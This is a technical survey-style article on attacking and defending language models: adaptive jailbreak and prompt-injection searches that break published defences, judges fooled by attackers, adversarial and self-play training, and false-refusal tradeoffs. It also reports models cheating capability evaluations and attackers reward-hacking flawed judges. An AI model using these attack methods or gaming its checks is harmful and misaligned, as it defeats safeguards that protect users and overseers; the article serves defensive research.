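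An agent's actions are easier to check, because software can record them. Nellessen and Kachman counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the forbidden tool call with the right details or leaked a specified piece of sensitive data. A judge therefore couldn't turn a refusal into a success, but it could still distort the attacker's reward. A success earned 1 point, the judge added up to 1 more for coherence, and the program halved the total if the judge detected a refusal. If the judge wrongly detected a refusal, a real success with a coherence score of 0.2 would earn 0.6 points instead of 1.2, which is less than a failed attempt with a coherence score of 0.8 could earn. The researchers spot-checked the refusal verdicts and found them consistent, so such errors may have been rare.

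Program checks can also be gamed. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited the task or its environment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents with file access that could read earlier results stored in their workspace. An attacker trained in a simulated bank or inbox could find a trick that works only in the simulation. Still, such flaws are usually specific bugs that someone can fix, whereas nobody has a complete list of the replies that will fool a judge.

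### When a noisy judge is good enough

An attacker doesn't need to trust every verdict, because the judge can discard most of the failures and a person can check the replies it flags. Nasr and colleagues did this check by hand for all of their attacks, to make sure that none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. The work is manageable even with a poor judge. At a precision of 0.3, a person reads about three flagged replies, on average, to find one real success. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10,000 failed attempts leaves 10 false alarms to read, which takes minutes.

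The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are compatible with this. StrongREJECT had already removed the refusals, which is what an attacker most needs from a judge, before the other judges failed to sort the remaining responses. A second judge is a poor final check because judges tend to be wrong about the same responses. An attacker can also tolerate missed successes, since a judge that misses 24% of them raises the number of attempts needed by about a third.

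Researchers already design attackers with weak judges in mind. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) assumes that the attacker may have no strong evaluator for its goals. A language model writes a grading guide for each goal, and a small 8-billion-parameter model, or even the target itself, does the grading. *Align to Misalign* (2026) improves the judge during the search by adjusting its scoring instructions until the scores match the outcomes of the attacks. This method reached a success rate of 88% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% on Claude Sonnet 4, both older models. But if a judge also determines those outcomes, the adjustment will make the scores agree with that judge's mistakes.

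Checking afterwards works less well for an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning. Training uses thousands of verdicts, too many for a person to read, and an inspection at the end can only reveal that the attacker used its computing budget to fool the judge. Spot checks during training would help, because there is time to notice the problem. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model had received between 234 and 804 rewards through a flaw before it was clearly exploiting it.

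How hard the final check is depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to make an agent take an action, a program can check the result with almost no effort, so the claim that attackers have a cheap success signal is strongest here. The claim also holds for harmful-looking text, as long as someone reads the flagged replies. If the attacker wants correct and useful instructions, the cheap signal shows only that the model has stopped refusing. The attacker must then trust the model's answer, find an expert or try the instructions out.

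## Why do defences trained on known attacks fail against new ones?

A developer can collect attacks that worked and train a model until it refuses all of them. To see why the next attack may still succeed, compare what the developer wants with what this training does. Let θ be the model's weights, a an attack, and L(θ, a) a loss that is high when the attack gets harmful help from the model. The developer wants to choose θ so as to

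minimize [ max over a in A of L(θ, a) ], subject to F(θ) ≤ c.

Here A is the set of all attacks anyone could send, F(θ) is the share of harmless requests the model refuses, and c is the largest such share the developer will accept. The formula uses the maximum because an attacker needs only one attack to work.

Nobody can compute that maximum, because nobody can list A. Training on a collection of n known attacks minimizes the average loss instead:

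(1/n) × [ L(θ, a₁) + L(θ, a₂) + … + L(θ, aₙ) ].

Suppose the loss is the probability that an attack succeeds, and the training set contains 1,000 attacks. If the model always blocks 999 of them and never blocks the other one, the average loss is 0.001 but the worst-case loss is 1. Attacks outside the training set aren't included in the average, so the model could fail on any number of them without changing the training loss.

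In most of machine learning, a low average error rate is good evidence of future performance, because future cases come from the same source as the training cases. A classifier that misreads one photo in 1,000 will probably keep doing so at about that rate. But an attacker who finds the one input that works can send it every time and share it with others, so an input that was 0.1% of the developer's collection may become 100% of what attackers send the model.

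*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes one compromise between the two formulas. The training program can shift weight towards the attacks that the model handles worst, within a set distance of the original data. If it could raise the weight of the one successful attack from 0.1% to 5%, that attack would contribute 0.05 to the loss instead of 0.001. But reweighting can't add a kind of request that the data lacks.

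### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading a low average attack success rate can be. They attacked twelve published defences, using methods tuned against each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the tuned attacks. The developers had mostly used static attacks, or general-purpose attack programs run with little compute and not adjusted to the defence.

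Defences of every type in the study failed. Two that add instructions to the model's prompt to keep it on its task let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Training on attacks did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injections, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. The jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers failed on all of the test requests. The search also beat detectors (safety classifiers that screen inputs), succeeding 71% of the time against one of the four and over 90% against the other three. The remaining defences depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker with no knowledge of it and 95% against an attacker who knew how it worked.

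Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable across defences, because they kept each defence's original type of test and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. The detector that failed 71% of the time isn't necessarily better than the prompts that failed 95%. Many of the prompt-injection results also come from a set of only 80 test cases.

The attackers also had generous conditions, with plenty of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. Those that learned by reinforcement learning could read how each defence worked in its developers' paper. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, but it provides little evidence about the resources this would take. Its results therefore refute the claims of near-zero attack success but do not show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited measure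 against unsophisticated attackers.

Static tests overstate a defence's strength partly because the attacks in public datasets are usually there because they worked on an older model. Developers can train on similar examples, or adjust a defence until the attack success rate on the dataset is close to zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences that merely report near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

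An adaptive test gives a closer estimate of the worst-case loss, but the estimate can't exceed it, because no attack a tester finds can have a loss above the maximum over A. Further searching can therefore raise the estimate but never lower it.

### What a model learns from a collection of attacks

Models can also fail on new attacks because refusal training covers far fewer kinds of input than pre-training. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes this as "mismatched generalization", in which the model knows some kinds of input from pre-training but rarely saw them in safety training. The model can understand and answer such requests well, but has had little training in refusing them.

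Restricting the defence to a single topic doesn't remove the problem. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping to make a bomb. They trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 known attacks on many harmful topics, including bomb-making, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data. Human judges counted an answer as a successful attack only if it contained actionable details that went well beyond Wikipedia.

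None of the three versions of the model failed on 321 existing jailbreaks, or on automated attacks that resembled the training data. But a hand-written jailbreak of a different kind succeeded against them in 10%, 50% and 60% of attempts. Each rate is based on only ten responses, so the apparent rise may be chance. A different automated attack succeeded 97%, 51% and 0% of the time. More training on attacks seems to have helped against this automated attack but not against the hand-written one. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

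A defence can do worse on new data even when nobody is trying to beat it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts using 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts. On new prompts from familiar datasets, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.912. The chance of a classifier rating a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

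The classifiers had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Several datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so any formatting quirk that identified the source also revealed the label. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most influential features got their predictive value from particular datasets. The gap remained on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and standard remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting, didn't close it. An attacker would presumably cause more failures, because Fomin only changed the source of the prompts and didn't select the ones the classifier handled worst.

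### Lessons from image classifiers

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of training-based defences to a mistake researchers had already made with image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers tried adding altered images to the training data. When they computed the alterations in advance, or used a weak method to find them, the classifier learned to handle those alterations but remained vulnerable to others.

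Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, moved the attack inside the training loop. They chose θ to

minimize { average over images x of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] },

where δ is a change to the image, S is the set of allowed changes, and y is the correct label. At each step of training, the program searches for the change that does most harm to the current version of the classifier, and then adjusts the weights to label the changed image correctly. The classifier can't simply memorize a list of alterations, because the program computes new ones as the weights change.

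The classifier's robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When the program found each large alteration in a single step, the classifier overfitted to those alterations and had no robustness against an attack that took many steps. When the attack used in training took many steps, the classifier was right under attack 89% of the time on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

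Those results held up when other researchers attacked the defence, which was unusual. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven of them mainly made it hard to compute a useful gradient, which tells the attacker how a change to each pixel affects the loss, but left the classifier vulnerable. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and broke six of these defences completely and one partly. The method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two, and it still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

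This robustness applies to the changes in S, but Athalye and colleagues point out that training on one measure of change gives only limited protection when the attacker uses another. Protection is also incomplete within S. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 models trained to resist changes of the same size on CIFAR-10. The most robust is 75.28% accurate under attack, so an attacker can still cause errors on about a quarter of the images. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people as well.

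Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's most robust model labels 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but Mądry and colleagues saw a similar loss with a single design, whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% when they trained it for robustness.

Image researchers also had two advantages that developers of language models lack. They could define S exactly, for example by letting each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. They could also get close to the maximum loss within S. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs on a given image ended with similar losses, so a single run was probably a good estimate of the worst case. Automated attacks on language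 models are less reliable, so a developer who trains a model against a live attacker can't conclude that no attack would work just because that attacker fails.

### How far safety training transfers

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They distinguish two reasons why adversarial training falls short. The training prompts may cover too little of the language that people could use, and the training procedure may fail to find the worst perturbation around each prompt. Earlier work had concentrated on perturbations. Hu and colleagues also widened the coverage by having a second model write many varied prompts for each harmful request and training on the 16 most effective.

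Two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, were tested on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack. A request counted as a failure if any of the attacks succeeded. Without a defence, both models failed on every request. The best earlier method reduced the failure rate to 77% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, and the new method reduced it to 36% and 18%.

With the earlier method on Llama, four of the five attacks succeeded on 4% of requests or fewer, and the fifth succeeded on 77%. The average across attacks, about 17%, is misleadingly reassuring because an attacker who could choose among the five would succeed on 77% of requests.

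The new method needed both of its parts. On the Llama model, training only on the wider range of prompts or only against the worst disturbances left the failure rate at 88%, while doing both reduced it to 36%. Widening the range of prompts helped gradually, with the strongest attack's success rate falling from 54% to 22% as the number of prompts per harmful request rose from 1 to 16.

However, the strongest test attack generated its prompts with the same technique that Hu and colleagues had used to make their training data, although the harmful requests came from a different benchmark. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from this attack. Against the other four, the best earlier methods did about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wide coverage helps than that it helps against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Hu and colleagues also counted successes with StrongREJECT,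 a judge that human raters often disagreed with in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the comparison between defences is probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

Hu and colleagues prove a bound for their method. Suppose the loss never exceeds M, and the prompts from the second model differ from natural ones by at most ε on average, where ε runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then the average loss on the generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average loss on natural prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two differ by at most 0.1. But nobody knows the true ε, and the bound applies only to the average loss over prompts. A prompt that makes up one in a million natural prompts adds at most a millionth of M to that average, but an attacker who finds it can use it as often as they like.

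Another approach is to stop models from learning superficial cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tests this on 7-billion-parameter models, using three published attack methods that weren't in the training data. Compared with standard training, the approach raised the average share of attacks blocked from 82.7% to 91.7% for models trained on example answers, and from 92.7% to 97.7% for models trained by reinforcement learning. Nearly three quarters of the gain in the second group came from one attack method, for which the share blocked rose from 84% to 95%.

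Developers may not need many attacks in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of a model's internal components. When the researchers trained it only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. The defence had apparently generalized from plain harmful requests to disguised ones.

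Safety training does transfer to some attacks that a model hasn't seen. These results don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, because most of the twelve defences they studied had also looked good on existing attacks. The 96.44% rejection rate is again an average. If the remaining 3.56% of attacks all use one method, an attacker who knows that method may need only one attempt.

### The cost in false refusals

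The cap on false refusals, F(θ) ≤ c, is hard to meet because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a safety classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. For every attack there are 9,999 harmless requests, so the classifier refuses

9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

harmless requests per attack. Even if it catches every attack, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. To get down to one false refusal per attack, the developer would need a false-refusal rate of about 0.01%. The true share of attacks varies between services, and at 1 in 100 the same classifier would refuse only one harmless request for every two attacks.

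By this standard, some promising defences refuse many harmless requests. When trained on plain requests, the defence in *AttentionSwitch* let through 98.52% of ordinary harmless requests, which would mean about 148 false refusals per attack. The method of Hu and colleagues lowered the Llama model's score on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals, from 66.0% to 46.4%. Earlier kinds of adversarial training lowered the score by about as much, so the method gave extra protection against the strongest attack with few additional false refusals.

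Detectors look much worse under a strict cap on false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity or gradients, on four older open-weight models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The highest average AUROC was 0.962, but with false alarms capped at 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. In the example above, that would mean about 240 false refusals for each attack caught. The attackers in this test did not try to adapt to the detectors.

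A small change in the allowed false-alarm rate could make a large difference to how many attacks a detector catches. One detector on Llama 2 caught 11.4% of one family of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them when the rate rose to 7.6%. Nearly all of those attacks had scores just below the threshold used at the lower rate.

Developers may also misjudge how many harmless requests they are blocking. Tehabsim and colleagues used a tidy set of written instructions to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. With the same thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks.

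The cap also means that improving protection against one kind of attack can weaken protection against another. Some detectors compare each prompt with a bank of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful examples in one such detector's bank with examples of an attack it was missing, then reset the threshold to keep false alarms near 5%. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

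On Mistral, however, the same change reduced detection of the targeted attack from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Swapping in ordinary harmful examples had much less effect on the other families, so the loss came mostly from the new examples. A developer who updates a detector after each newly reported attack would therefore have to retest it on all the old ones.

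## Can defenders train against an attacker that learns alongside them?

A developer who repeatedly collects attacks and trains a model to resist them is always working from attacks on an older version of the model. Mądry and colleagues avoided this problem with images by computing new attacks at every step of training. Self-play does something similar for language models, using an attacker that is also a language model and learns alongside the defender. Once the defender can block an attack, the attacker gets no reward for repeating it, so training pushes the attacker towards different ones. This gives the developer a supply of attacks on the current model, which a fixed collection can't provide.

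### How a round of self-play works

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a seed request, which is harmful half the time. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. It then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. A program converts these labels into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring requests and answers more likely.

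The defender's reward for each round is the sum of two terms. It gets +h for a harmless answer and −h for a harmful one. It also gets +r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −r for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the same sum with the opposite sign, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. With h and r both set to 1, three simple defenders would score as follows:

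| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | +2 | +2 | +2 |

If every request were harmful, a defender could get the top score by refusing everything. With harmless requests included, it scores higher by telling the two kinds apart. The harmless requests also give the attacker another way to win, by provoking a false refusal. The attacker gets a small extra reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, since its rewriting could otherwise change the balance between the two.

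*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender on requests that combine images and text. It keeps only new attacks that succeed in at least half of repeated tries, matches them with an equal number of harmless requests, and monitors the defender for false refusals. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a judge's score from 1 to 5 instead of yes/no labels. WaltzRL, which Liu and colleagues cite as concurrent work, trains its agents to collaborate for safety.

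### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Write x for the attacker's request, y for the defender's answer and R(x, y) for the defender's reward. Self-play looks for an attacker's strategy A and a defender's strategy D that solve

min over A of [ max over D of the average of R(x, y) ].

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its average reward by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible request safely. The proof assumes that the defender receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe answer, and 0 for a refusal, which counts as safe.

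Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request x₀ at equilibrium. The attacker could then send x₀ every time, and the defender would always get −1. Since the attacker can't gain by switching at equilibrium, the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it could gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The result is much stronger than a test because it covers requests the attacker never sends. In a talk on the method, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, the speaker hoped the loop would force the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks".

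However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. The Qwen2.5-14B model that Liu and colleagues trained still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. A defender at equilibrium would have given none, at least by the training judge's standards. Yet during training, the share of games in which the defender answered harmlessly had levelled off near 100%. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it can stall when the attacker finds no better attacks similar to its current ones, even if much better attacks exist.

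The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given request. Language models usually sample their answers, and then the same argument shows only that the average reward for each request isn't negative. Suppose a safe and helpful answer to some request earns 0.25 and an unsafe one earns −1. If one answer in five is unsafe, the average is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the proof doesn't rule this out. Anyone who could send that request repeatedly would soon get an unsafe answer.

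*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusing everything can be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which no answer earns more than a refusal, the defender gains nothing by answering, so the theorem's guarantee of safety does not extend to usefulness.

The proof also doesn't fully cover the two-part reward used in training. A harmful answer to a request that the judge considers harmless earns r − h. If h equals r, this is 0, the same reward as for refusing a harmless request, so the proof can't rule out such answers. It can if h is larger than r. This matters because the attacker is learning to write requests disguised well enough to fool the judge.

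"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge model, so even a perfect equilibrium would preserve the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training a model with one judge and scoring it with another. Safety still improved, so the gains probably don't come only from exploiting one judge, but this check can't detect errors that judges share.

### How much a moving attacker helps

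Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on fixed attacks, which shows what a learning attacker adds. In the main comparison, both kinds of training included ordinary helpful conversations to protect the quality of the model's answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came without a learning attacker. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks written by real users, the two kinds of training did about equally well (10.4% and 10.6%). Across all their safety tests, Liu and colleagues report an additional improvement of 17.33% from self-play.

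Without the ordinary conversations, self-play had a larger advantage. It reduced harmful answers to 27.2% on WildJailbreak and 4.0% on DAN, compared with 51.4% and 12.2% for fixed attacks. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Removing the private reasoning step avoided that loss on this model but made Llama 3.1 8B refuse almost half of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

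The size of the benefit is also uncertain. When La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks fell from 84.5% to 66.1%, about half the improvement in the original paper. The two papers evidently used different test settings, since their scores for the untrained model also differed.

Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. When the defender was fixed, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but 4.6 out of 35 is still far from covering the entire space of attacks.

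The self-play defenders were also more resistant to some attack programs they hadn't trained against. On Qwen2.5-14B, a program that revises its prompt after each reply succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% against the untrained model. A program that plans an attack over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Because both comparisons are with the untrained model, they don't separate the effect of training against an attacker that learns from the effect of safety training in general.

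Sharing weights between the attacker and defender may hold the attacker back. La Malfa and colleagues point out that when the defender resists an attack, training makes the defender's answer more likely and the attacker's request less likely in the same weights. When the attack succeeds, training reinforces the request while also working against the weakness it exploited. They instead froze the model and gave each side its own small set of additional weights. Against untrained models, the resulting attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

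The better attackers did not reliably produce better defenders. At 3 billion parameters, the defender with separate weights did better than Self-RedTeam's on all five attack benchmarks that the study scored by attack success rate. At 7 billion the results were mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam did better on four of the five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam trained all of the model's weights and the alternative trained only about 1% to 3% as many.

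### When the attacker stops winning

Training two separate models doesn't ensure variety either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* introduces AdvGRPO, in which the attacker and defender take turns learning by group relative policy optimization. During training, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. The researchers tried two published remedies, but these mainly affect word choice and did little to vary the strategy. This is consistent with the Self-RedTeam result, since an attacker can be more varied than one trained against a fixed defender and still be repetitive.

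The paper also compares several defenders trained from Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for Self-RedTeam and for AdvGame, which trains two separate models with a different algorithm, come from AdvGame's developers.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
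| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame's defender was the most robust but refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. But it answered 94.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 88.8% for AdvGRPO with the larger attacker, so the ranking on false refusals depends on the test. AdvGRPO improved much less on DAN than on WildJailbreak, and the researchers suggest this may be because the attacker's range was narrow.

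The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, and the attacker's initial skill also mattered. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Neither model learns from a group of attempts that all fail, so the researchers trained the attacker by itself first. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time on average against defenders trained with this head start and 32.1% without it, although results varied widely between runs.

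Villalta, Lopez and Correa ran into the same problem in a Stanford student project, *Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*. They repeatedly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter defender on the attacks that had beaten it, and the attacker's success rate fell to zero within four cycles. After that, the attacker's yes/no reward gave it little help in finding new attacks. The defender trained only on attacks paired with safe replies, so it may simply have learned to refuse most requests. The experiment is too small to show much about current models, but it illustrates how easily training can stall when one side wins.

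A defender can also lack a training signal because it fails too often. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 800 rewritten requests that the model had always answered. Most groups of attempts contained no refusals to reward, but training on the few that did raised the refusal rate on these requests to 48%. *CHASE* then trained the model to imitate its best refusals, adding synthetic ones where the model had produced none. A developer can therefore supply the missing feedback by writing a refusal, which is much easier than writing a successful attack for a stuck attacker.

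Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, tried to keep both sides learning by rewarding variety directly. They divided attacks into 120 types, combining 12 harm categories with 10 styles, and measured how evenly past successes were spread over these types using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each type. The attacker's reward for variety is

(increase in H from this attack) / (largest increase in H that any type would give),

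with a minimum of 0. An attack of the rarest type earns the full reward of 1, whether the collection contains a hundred attacks or a million. Unsuccessful attacks earn half as much, so the attacker still has some reason to explore.

Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the attack types, compared with 46% for an earlier method called MAGIC. But the entropy of its attacks was only slightly higher, at 3.457 compared with 3.382. These entropies correspond to an effective number of types, e^H, of about 32 for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. So DACE's attacker used most of the additional types rarely, and the number it used regularly was similar to MAGIC's.

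Yu and colleagues also address the opposite problem, in which a defender forgets how to block old attacks while it learns to block new ones. Their program stores successful attacks and mixes them into later training. For an attack that has since succeeded s times and failed f times, the estimated chance of success is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

With no failures, one success gives an estimate of 2/3 and ten successes give 11/12. The program reduces the counts of successes and failures by 10% each round, because evidence about older versions of the defender becomes less relevant. It chooses attacks to replay at random, favouring those with high estimates but sometimes picking uncertain ones. In the tests, defenders failed on less than 2% of attacks from earlier rounds, so they seem to have retained what they learned.

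### OpenAI's large-scale version

In July 2026, OpenAI described self-play on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*, aimed mainly at prompt injections. It had already reported using reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The newer attacker trained against many different defenders at once, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, though OpenAI doesn't give a figure.

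Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) that no single grader covers all the goals a prompt injection might have, and giving each scenario its own rule addresses this. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. A defender that ignores everything it reads will fail the task, so this second condition serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam.

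OpenAI finished training the attacker before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the loop. The equilibrium theorem doesn't apply here, since the attacker had stopped learning. There is still a slower loop across releases, because OpenAI had used progressively stronger attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.3.

On OpenAI's internal copy of a published prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. *GPT-Red* doesn't report how many attempts or how much time each side had, so part of the gap may be due to the system having more attempts. The system also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then achieved all three of its goals against the real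 one.

The defender also improved substantially. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections as the best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. One type of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red reached success rates of 95% or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than more refusals of legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no scores for capability or refusals.

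The 0.05% is an average over individual attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts and a 39% chance in 1,000. A 0.05% rate is a great improvement for a user who occasionally encounters an injection, but it is less reassuring for a service that many attackers can probe automatically.

### Resisting an unfamiliar attacker

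GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05% comes from scenarios outside its training, but the attacker was GPT-Red, which had also generated its training data. Other attackers may try things that GPT-Red never does, and the small studies suggest that this can make a big difference. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the defender failed on 1.56% to 3.44% of attacks from the attacker at the same stage of training. A Qwen2.5-7B defender trained with their method failed on 42.8% of requests under the strongest unfamiliar single-turn attack, and on 79.1% under an unfamiliar multi-turn attack when the attacker could try ten strategies on each request. These tests differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, but low failure against the training partner clearly did not predict low failure against unfamiliar attacks.

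An attacker may also fail against its training partner because the attacker has become weak. After 150 steps of training, the MAGIC attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time on average against four models it hadn't trained with. After 300 steps it succeeded only 14.3% of the time, below its 33.5% success rate before training. A developer who looked only at the training partner would have seen the attack success rate fall and might have concluded that the defender was getting stronger. The DACE attacker kept improving against the same four models, reaching 67.7%.

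Some of the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defender only on requests from their own attacker, then tested it on five other kinds of attack. The attacks' score, which combines whether the model answered with how specific and convincing the answer was, fell by 43.2% on average. A similar defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalize this way. But against an attack program that adapts to refusals, the improvement was only 20% to 28%, and hand-written jailbreaks from a public benchmark still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, even though it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests.

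For GPT-5.6, the most direct outside evidence comes from Yin and colleagues' small attacker. Against the more resistant of its two GPT-5.6 targets, it succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent and every case were equally hard, that would be about 6% per attempt, more than 100 times the rate in OpenAI's test. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ and the models may not be the same version of GPT-5.6. But Yin and colleagues' attacker could keep learning from a finished model that no longer adapted, as attackers usually can after a model is released.

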